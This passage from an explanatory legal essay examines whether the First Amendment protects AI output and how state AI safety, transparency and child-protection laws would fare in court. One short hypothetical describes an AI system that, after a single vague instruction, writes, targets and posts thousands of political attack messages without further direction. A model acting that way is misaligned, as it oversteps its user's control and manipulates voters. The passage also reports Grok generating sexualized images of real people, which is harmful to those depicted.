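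Lessig objected that listeners' interest in hearing political speech does not always make it protected. He pointed to *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), in which a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain foreigners, even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues replied that *Bluman* applies special rules about foreigners taking part in elections, and that *Lamont* remains good law. They are probably right about both cases, but *Bluman* still shows that a court can recognize listeners' interests and let the government restrict a speaker anyway.

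*Lamont* does not establish that the listener theory covers words nobody wrote, because, as Barthold acknowledges, a person wrote the propaganda in that case. The Supreme Court has also sometimes described the right to hear as a complement to someone else's right to speak, and other scholars would limit listeners' rights to communications that humans generated. Barthold and Volokh's group answer that a text is valuable because of what it does for the reader, wherever it came from. This is a good reason to extend the right to AI output, but the Supreme Court has not yet decided a case in which nobody wrote the words.

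In a hypothetical from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a man tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI", and the system writes, targets and posts thousands of attack messages without further instructions. If voters have a right to receive those messages, a state that bans autonomous electioneering has to justify the ban under the First Amendment, even if the man contributed almost nothing to their wording.

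Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that listeners have some rights, but they think courts usually protect those rights with a milder test, often intermediate scrutiny. Advertising law offers some support, since the Court protects advertising largely for the sake of consumers and reviews limits on it less strictly. Volokh and his co-authors had already offered a different explanation, that the Court protects advertising less because an advertiser can easily check its claims and has a strong profit motive to keep speaking. Neither reason applies to most chatbot answers. Their explanation removes one argument for weaker protection, but it doesn't establish that AI output deserves full protection.

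*Moody* adds little support for listeners' rights, because Kagan's reasoning concerned the rights of the company that compiles a feed. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that the Court has been moving in this direction since the 1970s, from protecting the circulation of information toward protecting the autonomy of editors. Mei thinks current doctrine protects AI-generated content and regrets the result. If this history is right, developers may do better with the editor theory than Volokh and his co-authors expected in 2023, since the listener theory depends heavily on older cases.

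### The model as a tool for the user's own speech

People also use models to write letters, speeches and articles that they publish as their own. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compared models to cameras. A camera expresses nothing itself, but several appeals courts have recognized a right to record police officers in public because people can use the recordings to tell others what happened. A state that banned people from drafting essays with AI would likewise interfere with their speech.

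Almost everyone in the debate accepts some version of this theory. Salib and colleagues call general AI systems tools for composing, transmitting or refining human expression. They disagree mainly about the strength of protection, which they think is weaker for tools than for speech itself. Rozenshtein has since said he was "almost positive" that courts would strike down a separate Minnesota law against political deepfakes, according to Fortune. The two positions are consistent, because someone who posts a fake video to mock a candidate is using it to say something, even if a model made every frame.

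Thayer, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, uses the comparison with tools to argue for more regulation. Because a chatbot mostly responds to its user's prompts, he likens it to the behavior-driven feeds that Kagan set aside in footnote 5 and concludes that it may receive less protection than a speaker. He recommends mandatory accounts, age checks and parental controls, and advises legislators to avoid rules that target particular content.

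The footnote gives Thayer's argument only limited support, because it left the status of even those feeds open, and most large developers train their chatbots to follow content standards. Thayer also writes that a chatbot is no more a "modern public square" than a child's diary is, but the First Amendment protects diaries, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots deserve less protection. His narrower point about age checks is stronger, because a rule requiring them for all chatbots, regardless of subject, would probably face only intermediate scrutiny.

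The tool theory is weakest when users are not trying to say anything. Sewell Setzer was mostly an audience for the characters he talked to, although he wrote his half of each conversation. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol isn't expressing a view either. For such uses, the argument has to rely on the right to receive information instead.

### An order to answer a political question

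Suppose a developer's employees write a rule that its chatbot must not recommend candidates. When a user asks who should be governor, the chatbot declines and summarizes both candidates' positions. The state then passes a law requiring every chatbot to answer such questions with a recommendation.

Under the editor theory, the developer has a strong case. People at the company chose to stay neutral, and the law overrides that choice, much as Florida's right-of-reply law did in *Tornillo*. The law would probably face strict scrutiny and fail. But the developer's evidence would matter. If the rule only told the model to avoid "controversial" subjects and let the model decide which subjects qualify, the case would look more like Barrett's example of an AI tool that decides what is hateful.

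If output is nobody's message, the recommendation that the law requires would be nobody's opinion, so the state could argue that it is not forcing anyone to speak. That argument does not account for the refusal. The policy of neutrality is short, written by people and easy for users to understand, so it is much more like an ordinary message than the rootworm answer is. Salib and his co-authors could accept this without giving up their general view.

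Listeners' rights would help the developer little, because the law would give users more information. The law would also do little to burden someone who uses the chatbot as a writing tool, since that person can delete a recommendation from a draft. Both theories would help the developer more if the state dictated which candidate the chatbot must recommend, because the state would then be slanting what users read and write. Even Thayer's approach would not help the state much, because the law singles out political questions.

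If the law instead banned chatbots from discussing candidates, the developer could still claim editorial judgment, but it would have to explain how answers that nobody there wrote are its expression. Users would have a much simpler objection, that the state is withholding political information from them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein concede that courts would rightly strike down a similar law, a ban on AI criticism of the government. A developer therefore needs the listener theory most when it challenges a ban, and the editor theory when it challenges a law that compels output.

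### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's law against "nudification", enacted in May 2026 with a single dissenting vote in the legislature, forbids one kind of AI output. Companies whose websites or software let users alter photos of real people with AI may not allow a user to make a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original photo of an identifiable person did not show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000.

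The state was responding to a serious problem. One report estimated that xAI's model Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It said that the law would violate the First Amendment rights of people who use Grok, as MPR News (2026) reported, which is close to the tool theory. The editor theory would suit the company less well here. xAI says that it already prohibits users from making nude images of real people without their consent, so for those images the state's rule and the company's own policy largely agree.

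Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Despite the usual rule in speech cases, Frank was not persuaded that xAI faced irreparable harm, because a company that feared such harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He also found the balance of harms favored the state "steeply". He did not decide whether the images or the software were protected speech, and said the constitutional questions needed a full examination, according to Outlook Business.

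The US Justice Department filed a statement in August that took no side on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, blocked enforcement while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is poor evidence of what the judges think about AI output. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December.

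The appeal may depend on a narrower question than whether Grok's images are speech, namely what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable. xAI describes the law as one of strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable even if it neither knew about an image nor intended anyone to make it. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) suggests that the Eighth Circuit may settle the state-of-mind question.

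The closest precedent may be *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but a bookseller who is liable even for books he hasn't read will stock only those he has checked, and the public will lose access to lawful books. xAI could argue that the threat of a $500,000 penalty will similarly lead it to block many lawful images. Minnesota could answer that Grok makes the images, whereas a bookseller only sells what others wrote, and that xAI can test and change its model, but a bookseller cannot change a book.

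## Would an AI safety law survive a First Amendment challenge?

Whether an AI safety law would survive depends on what it makes a company do. Most state AI safety laws passed so far require developers to publish information, which is compelled speech. Other laws and proposals would stop companies from releasing dangerous models, keep children away from chatbots, or make companies warn their users.

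### Safety frameworks and risk reports

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026). The statute is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

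The most worrying precedent for these laws is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. (The later case about SB 976 has the same name.) The Act applied to businesses whose online services children were likely to use. Before launching a new service, a business had to write a report on eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks and give the report to the state's attorney general on request.

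The Ninth Circuit kept this requirement blocked and applied strict scrutiny because the Act made businesses give opinions on a controversial subject and act as censors for the state. California replied that a company could assess the risk without judging any content. The judges tested that claim on California's own example, a student who researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more material about them. The company cannot tell whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders is harmful. The confidentiality of the reports made no difference, because forcing a company to make statements to officials still compels speech.

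The reports did not qualify for the less strict tests for commercial speech either. They were not advertisements, they went beyond the company's own products, and companies had no clear economic motive to write them. Under strict scrutiny the requirement probably failed, because California could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents about them, or enforced existing criminal laws.

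Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, welcomed the decision and expected it to help invalidate laws that require risk assessments, including AI laws. But the court wrote that a duty to report certain other types of risk "might not create a problem". It objected to this duty because the risk to be reported was that children would see disfavored speech.

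By contrast, a developer that assesses under SB 53 whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon is describing its own product and a physical danger. It doesn't have to decide which ideas are fit for children. If it thinks its model poses no such danger, it can say so in the report.

The resemblance still gives a challenger a serious argument. A catastrophic-risk report is a forecast rather than a count, and it is not an advertisement. It must also describe how the developer reduces the risk, which for a chatbot often means refusing to answer. Some people in the field think the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated, and the Ninth Circuit has treated scientific disagreement as a reason to deny *Zauderer* review in cases about cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods. In those cases, however, the state required companies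 to repeat a conclusion it had supplied.

A few weeks after the 2024 decision, Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, ruled against another California law, which required social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. He reasoned that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that the state could not make the company explain itself in the state's own categories. SB 53 falls between disclosing existing policies and reporting in the state's categories, since developers write their own frameworks but the state defines the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such frameworks voluntarily, which helps California because it suggests that the burden is modest. In Illinois, any duty to publish audit results is probably more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the audit itself, which is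 mostly inspection rather than speech.

In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled again on the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and vacated most of an injunction that had blocked all of it. The trial judge had accepted NetChoice's argument that the whole Act was content-based because it covered only services "likely to be accessed by children". But a service may be covered simply because its audience data show many children, and California suggested that Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo might qualify. The ruling on risk reports still stands because it was not part of this appeal.

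The 2026 decision makes it harder to invalidate an entire statute by challenging its definition of who is covered. That argument would be weaker still against SB 53, which identifies developers by computing power and revenue. But the court kept several rules blocked because they were probably too vague, including a ban on using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is much clearer, although a developer could still argue about which risks are "foreseeable".

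### xAI's challenge to a training-data law

The first appeal over an AI transparency law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

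Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes. He found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because it helps people compare products. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may wish to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that the law was really aimed at political bias in AI models. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute is meant to influence what models write.

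He was inclined to think that the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but he applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Bernal thought that xAI might eventually win under *Central Hudson* by proving that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than necessary. But he saw only "a distinct possibility of prevailing", and an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

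Bernal's choice of test is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, pointed to a 2019 decision on Berkeley's cell phone radiation notice, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures unrelated to preventing deception. The nonprofit also noted that the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* in *Moody* when it described how to review the Florida and Texas disclosure rules. This is weaker support because the Court did not decide whether those rules were valid.

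On appeal, xAI argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient state interest and that Bernal speculated about what California might prove later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California answered in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. In its brief, the Knight Institute asks for a relaxed standard whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

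Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, but a lawyer for the nonprofit told the publication that he expected the courts to favor California. A win for California would not guarantee that SB 53 is safe, because a forecast of catastrophe is harder to defend as purely factual than a list of datasets.

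### Warnings and notices to users

When a law requires a warning, the government usually decides the message, and the company has to show it to its own customers. Colorado passed a law requiring social media platforms to give young users notices about how social media affects their health. In *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a federal judge blocked it with a preliminary injunction in November 2025. Later suits challenge warning laws in Minnesota, California and New York.

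These laws are vulnerable because researchers disagree about how much social media harms young people's mental health, which will make it hard for a state to show that its warning is uncontroversial. The states' best precedent may be the Berkeley case, in which the city made retailers tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People disputed the danger, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the notice because it did not make retailers take sides in "a heated political controversy". The later glyphosate and acrylamide decisions were less favorable to required warnings. Sokhansanj and Arnold see an informal pattern in which judges are more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that explain how it works.

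A notice that the user is talking to an AI would probably pass *Zauderer* review, even if the courts accept xAI's narrow reading of that case, because it explains how the product works, is literally true and undisputed, and prevents a kind of deception. A developer's best objection would be to how often the notice must appear. An interactive fiction app could argue that constant reminders spoil the story for users who already know that the character is a machine.

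California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires both kinds of message. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and must disclose that such chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The first disclosure seems likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The second is closer to Colorado's warning, though its wording is mild.

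### Limits on releasing dangerous models

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than any of these laws. A frontier developer would have had to certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people. A developer that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against such uses. That requirement would have kept some developers from publishing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because a developer can't control what people do with downloaded weights.

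The NetChoice cases offer little guidance here. The closest is the 2024 decision on risk reports, in which the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies suppress harmful material. A court would probably rely more on older cases about software, which critics of SB 1047 often summarized as "code is speech".

The best-known case on whether code is speech is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish a program he had written. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 that the First Amendment protected his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, but it added that judges should consider what the code can do. In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld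 restrictions on software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found that courts have frequently upheld software regulations since then. A developer can therefore use these cases to show that the First Amendment applies, but they seldom help it defeat a regulation.

Salib and colleagues argued in 2024 that model weights have an even weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, since no human writes them and hardly anyone can read them. Researchers can now interpret more of a model's internal workings than they could then, but still no one writes the weights to communicate something. In the paper's view, SB 1047 regulated weights for what they do rather than what they express, so it should have faced intermediate scrutiny at most. Salib and colleagues compared it to a ban on outdoor fires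 during a drought, which is constitutional even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object only to extreme versions, such as regulators rejecting every safety certificate without reading it.

The comparison works well for weights but less well for what models write. An official can enforce a fire ban without knowing what an effigy represents, but someone testing a model for bioweapon instructions has to read its answers to judge their subject. Mark and Scher therefore think a court might treat some mandatory safety tests as content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

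They believe a state could win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. That reasoning should extend more easily to biological weapons than to a loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too speculative.

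A law that requires a government license before release raises a further problem, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak. Mark and Scher say such a scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. SB 1047 was probably less exposed to this objection because it relied on developers' own certificates.

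A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend than a limit on releasing models. Under the Pentagon Papers decision of 1971, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

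Mark and Scher advise legislators to be cautious and assume that courts will give AI models strong protection. A law that can pass strict scrutiny will also pass the milder tests, and they still expect well-drafted approval rules to survive. But a law narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny may miss dangers that its drafters did not think to name.

### Limits on minors' use of chatbots

States have done better recently with rules about children's access. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because a state may keep pornography from minors and the law burdened adults only incidentally. A law requiring age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play would closely resemble the Texas law.

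A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because minors have a right to read most of what it writes. The Supreme Court said in a 2011 case about video games that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A law that barred minors from discussing particular subjects with a chatbot would probably face strict scrutiny.

A rule that applies regardless of subject is more likely to survive. Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. A trial judge had blocked the law, but in June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled for the state against NetChoice. The Eleventh Circuit has likewise let Florida and Georgia enforce their laws on minors' accounts. A parental consent rule for companion chatbots would resemble these laws. If the rule covered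 every chatbot, including those that children use for homework, the state would have more trouble showing that it burdened no more speech than necessary.

The safest design may be one that changes a child's settings without blocking access. The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act lets a business either estimate its users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against this rule because NetChoice had not shown that the rule kept anyone from seeing content. The court distinguished *Paxton*, which NetChoice had relied on, because that case concerned age checks that people had to pass before entering a site.

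### Rewriting a risky clause

Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product and how people develop or use it, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The blocked California clause on risk reports ignored all of this advice. Suppose a state copied it into a chatbot law, so that developers had to report whether a chatbot could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. A safer version might read:

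> A developer shall post on its website, for each chatbot it offers to the public, (a) the date, method and results of any pre-release test it ran of how the chatbot responds to users under 18; (b) any written policy it applies to those users; and (c) any parental controls it offers, and whether they are on by default.

Under the new clause, the developer reports whether tests took place instead of predicting harm. The clause leaves out the word "harmful", so the developer no longer has to decide what the state means by it. A parent could use all three items to choose between chatbots, and Bernal gave similar reasons for treating AB 2013 as commercial speech. Item (b) requires only the company's existing policies, in its own words, which *X Corp.* suggests a state may require. The clause also drops the duty to reduce the risk, which had led the Ninth Circuit to object to censorship.

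The state also gets less from this version, because a developer that ran no tests can post a page saying so. The state could require testing, but it would then have to specify what to test for, and a word like "harmful" would bring back the old problem. A safer requirement would name something a developer can count, such as how often the chatbot gives a crisis line's number when a test user mentions suicide.
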